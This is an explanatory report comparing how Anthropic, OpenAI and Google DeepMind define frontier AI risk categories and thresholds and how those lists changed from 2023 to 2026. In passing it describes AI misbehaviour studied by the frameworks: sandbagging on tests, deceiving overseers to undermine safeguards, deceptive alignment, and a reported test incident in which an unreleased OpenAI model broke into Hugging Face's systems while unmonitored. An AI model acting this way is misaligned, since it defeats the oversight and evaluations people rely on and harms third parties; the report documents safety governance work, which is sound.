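# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide frontier AI risk into categories

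## What the three frameworks are and what a risk category does in them

A frontier safety framework sets out which severe harms an AI developer's most capable models might help cause, how the developer tests for the dangerous abilities, and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework. Google has the Frontier Safety Framework, which applies to the Gemini models built by its laboratory Google DeepMind. The first versions appeared between September 2023 and May 2024, and the companies have since rewritten all three. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from April 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, from April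 2025.

In all three frameworks, the company names a severe harm, works out what a model would have to be able to do to cause it, tests for that ability, and responds if the model has it. The companies focus on capabilities because most of these harms have never happened, so there are no past cases to count.

A risk category is a class of severe harm that a company assesses separately, such as cyber attack. Google calls this a "risk domain". A threshold is a level of capability within a category at which the company calls for stronger safeguards or a stronger argument that the model is safe. OpenAI has two thresholds in each of its main categories, High and Critical. Google's main threshold is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), and in some categories it adds a lower one, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL). Anthropic has no separate layer of categories. Its policy consists of a table of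 four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses the term "capability or usage threshold" because one of the four depends partly on how heavily people rely on an AI system and how much access they give it. A company can change its policy substantially by moving a threshold, even if its list of categories stays the same.

### One category from threat to safeguard

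In OpenAI's category for biological and chemical weapons, for example, the threat is that terrorists and other non-state actors would attack more often, using agents already known to science. OpenAI derives its High threshold from this threat. A model crosses the threshold if it gives "novices", people with a basic technical background in a relevant field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could achieve with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The usual word for this added ability is uplift, and the tools a person would have without the model are the baseline.

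The tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. They measure how useful the model's information would be to someone building a weapon and how well the model can use relevant tools itself, for instance to order materials. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and for each one it sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached the threshold. Slower studies, such as probing by human experts or laboratory trials by outside groups, then check the results. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might find a way around refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It prioritizes biological tests and uses them as a proxy for the chemical half of the category because it considers biological threats potentially worse.

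The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The Group considers the scores, but they don't determine its decision. If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI requires security controls against theft of the model and, before releasing it outside the company, safeguards against misuse. The Group judges whether these measures are sufficient and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. A committee of the board oversees that decision.

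Companies do all of this work only for the categories on their lists. OpenAI calls the classes that have thresholds and required safeguards Tracked Categories, and it commits to publishing test results for each of them with major releases, usually in a system card, a developer's report on one model. It also has Research Categories, which it only studies, and it promises summaries of those findings "where feasible". Nuclear and radiological weapons are a Research Category at OpenAI. Google puts them in one category with chemical and biological weapons, abbreviated CBRN, and Anthropic's four thresholds leave them out. Readers can therefore expect the nuclear findings in the three companies' reports to differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

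### How a harm gets onto the list

OpenAI is the only one of the three to publish a set of admission criteria, which it drew in part from a similar framework by Meta. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets all five:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
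- Severe: at least one plausible threat in the area would do harm on the scale that OpenAI defines as severe.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could now bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of perpetrator or at that cost. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the comparison.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

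Under the second criterion, a harm may be plausible and enormous and still stay off the list because nobody can test for it properly. OpenAI does not match its exclusions to the criteria one by one, but its reasons for leaving nuclear weapons in the research class suggest this criterion. It says much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so it cannot fully study the risk in the open. It gives a similar reason for a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, saying its own account of that threat is too immature. The fifth criterion tends to exclude harms that build up slowly and that a society could still reverse, however large they become.

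Google starts from a broad survey of risks and picks out the areas where its early research suggests significant or severe harm is most likely. Within each area, it analyses the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm and sets the critical capability level (CCL) at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one. Google has no published test of measurability that a risk must pass to become a category. It lists harmful manipulation even though it calls the research nascent and the threshold exploratory, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit its criteria.

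Anthropic's rule is the loosest. Anthropic wants to limit the policy to "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and deals with other harms elsewhere, for instance in its usage rules. It does not explain in the policy how it ranks one catastrophic risk above another. In February 2026 it introduced Risk Reports, periodic reports on all its in-scope models, in which it must explain its criteria and cover at least the threats in the table. Measurability still has some influence. The threshold for automated research lists energy, robotics and weapons development alongside AI, but Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because this is easier to assess.

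### How bad the harm has to be

Only OpenAI quantifies the harm its framework covers. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Google uses two grades, "severe" for its CCLs and "significant" for its TCLs, but its glossary describes the lower grade only as harm that is significant but not severe, and neither term is defined. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples.

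An attack that kills five thousand people counts as severe under OpenAI's definition. Readers outside Google can't tell from Google DeepMind's framework whether it would be severe or only significant. On an ordinary reading, it falls well short of Anthropic's examples, though Anthropic is more specific in places. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has in mind events with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

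OpenAI's figures help to decide which categories belong on the list, but they are less useful for assessing a model, because no test returns an expected number of deaths. Whether a certain level of help to novices could lead to thousands of casualties remains a matter of judgement. Google concedes that its own assessments will often be partly subjective. The companies' definitions also need not match the legal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its obligations under the EU's AI Act, warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and Anthropic uses the definition in California's law SB 53 in a separate document.

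### Misuse and misalignment

Severe harm can come from misuse, in which a person causes it with the model's help, or from misalignment, in which the model itself pursues ends that its developer or user did not intend. The two require largely different safeguards. Against malicious users, OpenAI relies on refusals that are hard to circumvent, monitoring that catches offenders in time, and limiting access to people it trusts. Against a misaligned model, it would instead have to show, for example, that the model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own, that it follows instructions reliably, or that its overseers would notice and stop it.

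Google builds the distinction between misuse and misalignment into its categories. CBRN, cyber attack and harmful manipulation are misuse risks, while a fourth category combines misalignment with machine learning research and development (ML R&D), the ability of models to speed up AI research. Anthropic also gives misalignment its own threshold. OpenAI treats misalignment as one way harm may arise within a category, and the category determines whether OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on version 2, says that only the cyber category triggers these safeguards. That is correct for the table of thresholds, which calls for them before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. Elsewhere in the framework, though, one potential response OpenAI lists for long-range autonomy (a Research Category)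 is that any model that reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category should have a report on safeguards against misalignment.

A developer's own employees are a harder case. Google judges that background checks and access limits already deal with insider misuse at its current misuse thresholds. For much more capable systems that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive.

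### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

At OpenAI and Google, the consequences depend on the threshold and on what the company wants to do with the model next.

| Threshold | Release outside the company | Use inside the company | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | For cyber, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | Security controls |
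| OpenAI, Critical | Safeguards to a Critical standard | Safeguards, whatever the plans for release | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| Google, misuse CCL | Acceptable remaining risk, with a safety case | No deployment safeguards required | Adequate security for the model |
| Google, ML R&D CCL | Acceptable remaining risk, with a safety case | The same, for high-risk uses | Adequate security for the model |
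| Google, TCL | Acceptable remaining risk, without a safety case | The same for high-risk uses, under the misalignment TCL only | Adequate security for the model |

A safety case is an assessable argument that the developer has reduced a severe risk to an acceptable level. Google also sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) so that it can prepare a response before a model reaches one.

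In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before release. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*, the first model at that level, and described stronger safeguards.

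This does not quite fit the written rule. Version 2 calls for a halt to development until a Critical standard exists. The August pause covered only part of the work, though OpenAI had not yet made its final determination. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document in August because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. The posts of 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* page include no new version, so the designation appears to have come before the update.

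Anthropic gave up this kind of rule in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Its table therefore has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it declines to promise on its own. The two can differ widely. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, extend them to more uses and advise policymakers. For the industry, it recommends security that would probably have to reach the fourth level on a scale by the research organisation RAND, enough to frustrate even well-resourced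 attackers.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level can show strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It may pause in other cases too, but does not commit to doing so.

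OpenAI and Google also take their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully adding to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google may count the weak safeguards of other public models as a reason its own release adds little risk, and it sets no such conditions. When such an argument plays a major part in a decision at Anthropic, the company must publish an analysis of the competition, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

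## How each list of categories changed from 2023 to 2026

Since September 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published fifteen versions of their frameworks: nine from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and four from Google. In the table below, "threshold" means that the company had set a capability level at which it would strengthen its safeguards or its safety argument. "Studied only" means that it named the risk as something to investigate, or proposed only a provisional level. "Absent" means that the framework did not include the risk, though the company may test for it or forbid a related use under other policies.

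| Version | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Cyber attack | Persuasion and manipulation | Automated AI research | Autonomy | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, Sept 2023 | Threshold | Studied only | Studied only | Absent | Studied only | Threshold | Absent |
| Anthropic 2.0, Oct 2024 | Threshold | Threshold | Studied only | Studied only | Threshold | Studied only | Absent |
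| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Studied only | Studied only | Threshold | Studied only | Absent |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Studied only | Studied only | Threshold | Studied only | Absent |
| Anthropic 3.0, Feb 2026 | Threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent | Threshold | Absent | Threshold |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent | Threshold | Absent | Threshold |
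| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent | Threshold | Absent | Threshold |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent | Threshold | Absent | Threshold |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent | Threshold | Absent | Threshold |
| OpenAI beta, Dec 2023 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Absent |
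| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Threshold | Studied only | Threshold | Absent | Threshold | Studied only | Studied only |
| Google 1.0, May 2024 | Threshold (biological only) | Absent | Threshold | Absent | Threshold | Threshold | Absent |
| Google 2.0, Feb 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Absent | Threshold | Absent | Threshold |
| Google 3.0, Sept 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Absent | Threshold |
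| Google 3.1, April 2026 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Absent | Threshold |

The autonomy column covers a model's ability to act for long stretches, or to survive and copy itself, without human help. The misalignment column covers thresholds for, and research on, models that work against the people running them. Anthropic's policy has been based on a table of four thresholds since version 3.0, so the rows for those versions list everything outside that table as absent.

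Biological weapons are the only risk with a threshold in all fifteen versions. Automated AI research has one in every version except Anthropic's first policy. The companies have disagreed most about persuasion and nuclear weapons. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, and Google added harmful manipulation five months later. Google added nuclear and radiological weapons in 2025 and has kept them, while OpenAI moved them to its research class. Anthropic added a threshold for them in 2024 and removed it in 2026.

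The table has no row for OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 because it is a compliance framework, a separate document in which a developer describes its safety practices in the terms a law or code requires. In it, OpenAI covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category in its Preparedness Framework.

### Anthropic

Anthropic built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level consisted of a class of models and the safeguards they needed. A model would reach the third level, ASL-3, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself. The misuse criterion was a single broad threshold. Anthropic planned to test for biological weapons first and to work with experts on other weapons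 and on cyber attack later. Automated AI research appeared only in a sketch of ASL-4. In a post on version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, changed the list more than any other version before 2026. Anthropic replaced the broad misuse threshold with one for CBRN weapons, which added nuclear and radiological weapons. It also added a threshold for automated AI research. It replaced the self-replication threshold with a checkpoint on general autonomy, at which it would test a model further but would not have to strengthen its safeguards. It kept cyber attacks on the list as a subject for investigation and added persuasion as a subject on which it was consulting experts.

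The general reason was a year's experience of running the policy. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists where it had fallen short of the letter of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without revising the policy, though the text could be read as requiring a revision. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests in one domain had not been designed to provide the safety margin mentioned in the policy, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of this had put safety at much risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance. It extended the testing interval to six months. These procedural lessons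 do little to explain why Anthropic added a threshold for one risk and removed one for another.

In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic added a higher CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split its AI research threshold in two. Under version 2.0, a model could cross that threshold either by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. Version 2.1 gave each ability its own threshold and required safeguards. Neither change shows in the table because the cells already read "threshold". Anthropic wanted to make clear which capabilities called for protection beyond ASL-3, and it promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards.

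Version 2.2 followed six weeks later and did not change the list. Anthropic amended a footnote on which attackers ASL-3 security had to protect against. The earlier text exempted highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, and the new text extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic calls this a minor revision, but it reduced the security required once a model crosses an ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month.

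Version 3.0 (February 2026) was a complete rewrite. Anthropic removed the autonomy checkpoint and dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its weapons thresholds. It set no threshold for cyber attacks or persuasion, which it had previously listed for study. It kept the threshold for automated research but expanded it to include other fields alongside AI.

The rewrite added a threshold for misalignment, which the policy had previously covered through its AI research category. Version 2.2 required Anthropic, if a model crossed the lower AI research threshold, to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out a crossing with confidence. It published a report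 on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

Anthropic's general reasons for the rewrite concerned thresholds and commitments more than the list of risks. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal that could persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, Anthropic found its models in a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, they passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

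Governments had also moved slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for the higher levels looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites RAND, which describes its own highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

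In the post, Anthropic candidly explains why it loosened its commitments, but it gives no reason for leaving nuclear weapons or cyber attack out of its categories. It doesn't discuss whether the ambiguity it describes for biology also applied to either of them.

The four versions since then have kept the same thresholds by name. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated more plainly that Anthropic could still pause development whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and refined the rules for updates on individual models between the periodic reports. Version 3.4 made further wording changes in July.

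### OpenAI

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023 and called it a living document. Its four categories were cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, and each had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. This was the broadest set of thresholds that any of the three companies has published, although it had no separate category for misalignment.

The beta stayed in force for sixteen months, until version 2 came out in April 2025. In an update prepared for the Paris AI summit that February, OpenAI (2025) said it was revising the framework and would refine its thresholds and safeguards. It attributed the changes to a year of testing, expert advice and new research.

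OpenAI made more kinds of change in this one revision than the other companies made in any of theirs:

- It split model autonomy three ways. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories. The split was therefore also a demotion for two of the three parts.
- It demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to study only and kept chemical and biological weapons as a Tracked Category.
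- It removed persuasion from the framework and left it to its usage policies, its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse.
- It added two Research Categories, both concerned with misalignment. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test from how it would perform in real use. The other is the undermining of safeguards, for example by deceiving its overseers.

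OpenAI kept cybersecurity on its list under the same name. It also removed the low and medium levels from every category because it had not used them in running the framework.

OpenAI announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The framework gives more practical reasons. Until then, OpenAI had been able to rely on its models being too weak to cause severe harm, even without safeguards. It now expected models that could do new science and act on their own, so it would need safeguards that worked. It was also releasing models more often and needed faster tests. Finally, it wanted to share its current thinking with a growing number of developers.

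Those reasons explain the new emphasis on automated tests and on evidence that safeguards work. OpenAI called its earlier way of checking safeguards "flawed" because it had only rerun the capability tests on the protected model. The changes to the list come instead from the five criteria for including a category that OpenAI introduced in the same document. Because OpenAI published the criteria and the new list together, no outsider could check in advance how the criteria would sort the old categories.

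In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected to OpenAI's removal of persuasion. He found the company's argument unconvincing and pointed out that the beta had included a Critical threshold for this category. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI still had to do its part. OpenAI is no longer committed to publishing a persuasion result with each major release, and since persuasion is not a Research Category either, it has not promised summaries of its findings.

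### Google

Google DeepMind has changed its list more steadily, mostly by adding to it. It lists four versions: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026).

The first version of Google's framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D. Google presented it as exploratory and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025. Version 2.0 renamed biosecurity CBRN and widened it to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also removed autonomy as a separate domain and replaced it with deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control, with thresholds for how well a model could reason its way to doing so. The two risks overlap, but the old autonomy threshold concerned a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself, whether or not it was deceiving anyone.

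Google added harmful manipulation as a category in version 3.0. It also expanded how it addresses misalignment by attaching new procedures to the ML R&D thresholds, including safety reviews before large-scale internal use. It explained the changes in general terms, citing lessons from using the earlier versions, work with outside experts, and developing practice in the field.

In version 3.1, Google combined misalignment and ML R&D, previously separate, into one domain. It also added a lower tier of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), in some domains, but no new risks. Google explains such revisions by saying that it will develop the framework as it identifies "new and emerging risks". That fits the addition of harmful manipulation, but it does not explain a removal or a merger.

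### When names and thresholds change separately

Some changes aren't clear from the headings alone. OpenAI's "AI Self-improvement" took the place of the beta's "Model Autonomy", but it covers only the part of the old category that concerns AI research. A model that could survive and copy itself on stolen computers, but couldn't help researchers, would have belonged in a category with thresholds in 2024, whereas since April 2025 it has belonged in one that OpenAI studies but sets no thresholds for.

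Some renames don't change the substance. OpenAI used to publish its test results in a "Preparedness Scorecard" and now compiles them in a "Capabilities Report", but the new name doesn't affect which risks it tests for.

A category's definition can also change while its heading stays the same, which is harder to spot from a list of headings. The best-documented example is version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0 had described the threshold for AI research as the point at which AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity.

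The difference matters because research depends on more than researchers' time. If AI tools let every researcher do twice as much work but the company has no more chips for experiments, progress might speed up by much less than a factor of two. The model would then have crossed the threshold on the productivity reading, but it may be well short of it on the other. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress in capabilities, and said that this clarification did not significantly change the policy. But for anyone who had understood version 3.0 to mean productivity, the threshold rose.

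In version 3.3, Anthropic went beyond clarification and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) "to better track the threat model of concern", meaning the specific way it expects harm to occur. The name stayed the same, so a statement that a model falls below CB-2 has a somewhat different meaning depending on whether Anthropic made it before or after 26 May 2026. In version 3.4, less than three months later, Anthropic again reworded thresholds and kept their names. Anyone following its results over 2026 needs to know which version was in force on the date of each report. The table above does not show this because all five rows for version 3 are identical.

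In version 2, OpenAI rewrote the High threshold for cybersecurity but kept the beta's Critical threshold almost word for word. This is somewhat relevant to the news of August 2026.

### OpenAI's announced revision

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework again. As background, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capability and an incident during testing in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

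News reports described OpenAI's plan to change its safety framework in stronger terms than the company did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already under way and that most of the framework dated to 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, dated most of it to December 2023. In its own post, OpenAI says only that it "will evolve" the framework.

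OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber attack dates from the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework. In 2025, OpenAI added the five criteria for deciding which risks to track, the Research Categories and the self-improvement category. It defines both self-improvement thresholds by comparison with the state of research in 2024.

OpenAI has not said that it will add or remove any category. It wants the revised framework to unify its safeguards "across training and deployment" and to reflect more accurately what future models can do and where they operate. Version 2 mainly covers the release of models and requires fewer safeguards during development unless a model reaches Critical. The Hugging Face incident happened before any release. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every run in which a model could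 use tools. Constantin reports that the model responsible was not monitored at all, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

The measures OpenAI had taken by August suggest one direction for the revision. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its existing model Sol, regardless of risk category. A second rule does depend on a category. After OpenAI found on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cyber, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If OpenAI writes the first kind of rule into the framework, a model could face strict safeguards before anyone has decided which category it is dangerous in. The list of categories would then matter less for safety during development, though it would still determine which test results OpenAI publishes.

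OpenAI set no date for the revision, and no new version is known as of December 2026. When OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, it linked to the framework of April 2025. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI rated the model Critical and had rated its predecessor High, so the two levels of version 2 were still in use. Later that month OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post on protections during research, internal use and public release. The revision is supposed to cover the same topics, but the post is not a new framework.

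In version 2, OpenAI commits to reviewing the document at least once a year, though a review doesn't have to lead to a new version. Until OpenAI publishes one, the April 2025 list still applies to its results. The latest known versions from the other two companies are Anthropic's 3.4 and Google's 3.1.

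## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons, but they disagree about which other weapons belong in the same category. Google widened its category from biosecurity to CBRN in 2025, while OpenAI and later Anthropic stopped setting thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons.

Anthropic made this change in version 3.0 of its policy and gave no reason. In the same version, it set separate thresholds for existing and novel chemical and biological weapons.

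OpenAI explained its choice of categories in some detail. It now groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together only in the framework it wrote for regulators.

### Whether the four types belong together

An attacker needs knowledge, materials and facilities. A language model mainly supplies knowledge, so it should help attackers most where lack of knowledge is the main obstacle. The more the weapon types differ in this respect, the stronger the case for putting them in separate categories.

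According to OpenAI, basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but the information and expertise needed to build a working weapon are extensive and classified. OpenAI also lists physical barriers, such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model could not remove even if it answered every question correctly.

The companies describe biological and chemical weapons differently from nuclear weapons. OpenAI defines its biological and chemical category by a model's ability to widen access to research, expert knowledge, skills and help with laboratory work. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic calls scarce human expertise "currently the primary barrier" to developing them. If Anthropic is right, a model that supplies the expertise removes the main obstacle. Materials still matter, and OpenAI's biological tests include a stage on acquiring them.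 Neither company quantifies how much each obstacle adds to the difficulty, so the contrast with nuclear weapons is plausible but rests on judgement.

OpenAI says much less about radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It calls the risks "related but distinct" and expects its nuclear research to inform its work on them. But its argument about secret designs and fissile material does not obviously apply, because a radiological weapon needs neither. OpenAI gives nuclear risks priority in its research because it considers them much more severe. Lower severity might justify leaving radiological weapons off a list that starts at thousands of casualties, but OpenAI does not make that argument. It documents its reasons for moving nuclear weapons to the research class, and seems to have moved radiological weapons along with them.

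The category that OpenAI kept has a similar gap, because OpenAI also uses biological tests in place of chemical ones. The greater severity of biological threats is a good reason to test biology first, but a model that is weak in biology may still be strong in chemistry, and it could stay below OpenAI's threshold without anyone noticing.

The four types of weapon also differ in who could plausibly build them. The CBRN threshold in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy concerned people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. It is hard to imagine a model getting such people past the physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon, so including nuclear weapons in that threshold probably added little protection. A government programme with money and equipment is a more realistic user, and a useful nuclear threshold would have to address such programmes.

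In his commentary on OpenAI's revision, thezvi accepted the narrowing but criticised other parts of the document. He considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four threats. That supports focusing most testing on biology, but it is a weaker reason to have no thresholds for the rest, since a smaller threat can still be severe by OpenAI's own definition.

One argument for a single category is that the safeguards are largely the same for all four types of weapon. Google has one process for its whole CBRN category, and the measures it lists include training models to be safe, monitoring use, moderating accounts and verifying users. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, but it still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about them and tests the refusals. A company that drops a weapon type from its thresholds may therefore save little work on safeguards,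 while giving up its commitment to assess how much a model could help with that type of weapon and to hold back a release if it could help too much.

A combined category can also identify a model that is moderately helpful with several weapons but would fall below a separate threshold for each. Google defines its critical capability level (CCL) by the harm that a model's help would add, whichever weapon is involved, so small contributions across several types could in principle add up to reach it. But a combined result is less informative, because a reader who learns that a model is below a CBRN threshold can't tell whether anyone tested it on nuclear questions, or whether the result comes almost entirely from biology.

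These arguments are compatible, because a company could keep all four weapon types on its list and give each one its own threshold and tests, suited to the people who might build it. None of the three companies does this. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped setting thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons when they separated them from chemical and biological weapons, and Google applies the same thresholds to all four.

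### Whom the thresholds concern, and with what weapon

The current thresholds differ in which weapons they include and in other ways. Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

| Threshold | Who would gain the ability | Weapon | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background | Chemical or biological | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None stated |
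| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Novel chemical or biological | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical | More likely and more frequent terror attacks | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model acting without people | Highly dangerous novel threat; for a model acting alone, any regulated or novel biological threat | Possibly millions of deaths | None stated |
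| Google, CCL | Actors with low to medium resources | Any CBRN weapon | Additional expected harm at a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Google, TCL | Actors with low to medium resources | Any CBRN weapon | Material risk of significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold are similar because both concern people with some technical training and weapons that others have made before. Google describes attackers by their resources and does not mention their education. A biologist with a doctorate and very little money is a low-resourced actor for Google but not a novice for OpenAI. A rich group with no scientists is a novice for OpenAI but not a low-resourced actor for Google. Most real attackers probably lack both money and training, so the definitions will often agree. They can differ for a lone expert, who already has the knowledge and may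 gain something else from the model, such as speed.

The companies' categories also cover different parts of an attack. Google's includes help with any stage, from developing a weapon to carrying out the attack. Anthropic's applies only if the model helps people make or obtain a weapon and also deploy it. OpenAI's High threshold mentions only creating a threat, although the company's tests extend to the release stage.

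A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it enables an expert to develop a threat comparable to a new agent in Class A, a group of biological agents defined by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OpenAI describes these agents as having high mortality and spreading easily. The second is that the model, once connected to tools and equipment, can complete all the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help, even if regulators already know about the threat. Neither Anthropic nor Google has an equivalent of the second condition in this category. If a model ran a laboratory by itself to make a known agent, OpenAI would classify it as Critical, while the other two would assess it by how much it helped people.

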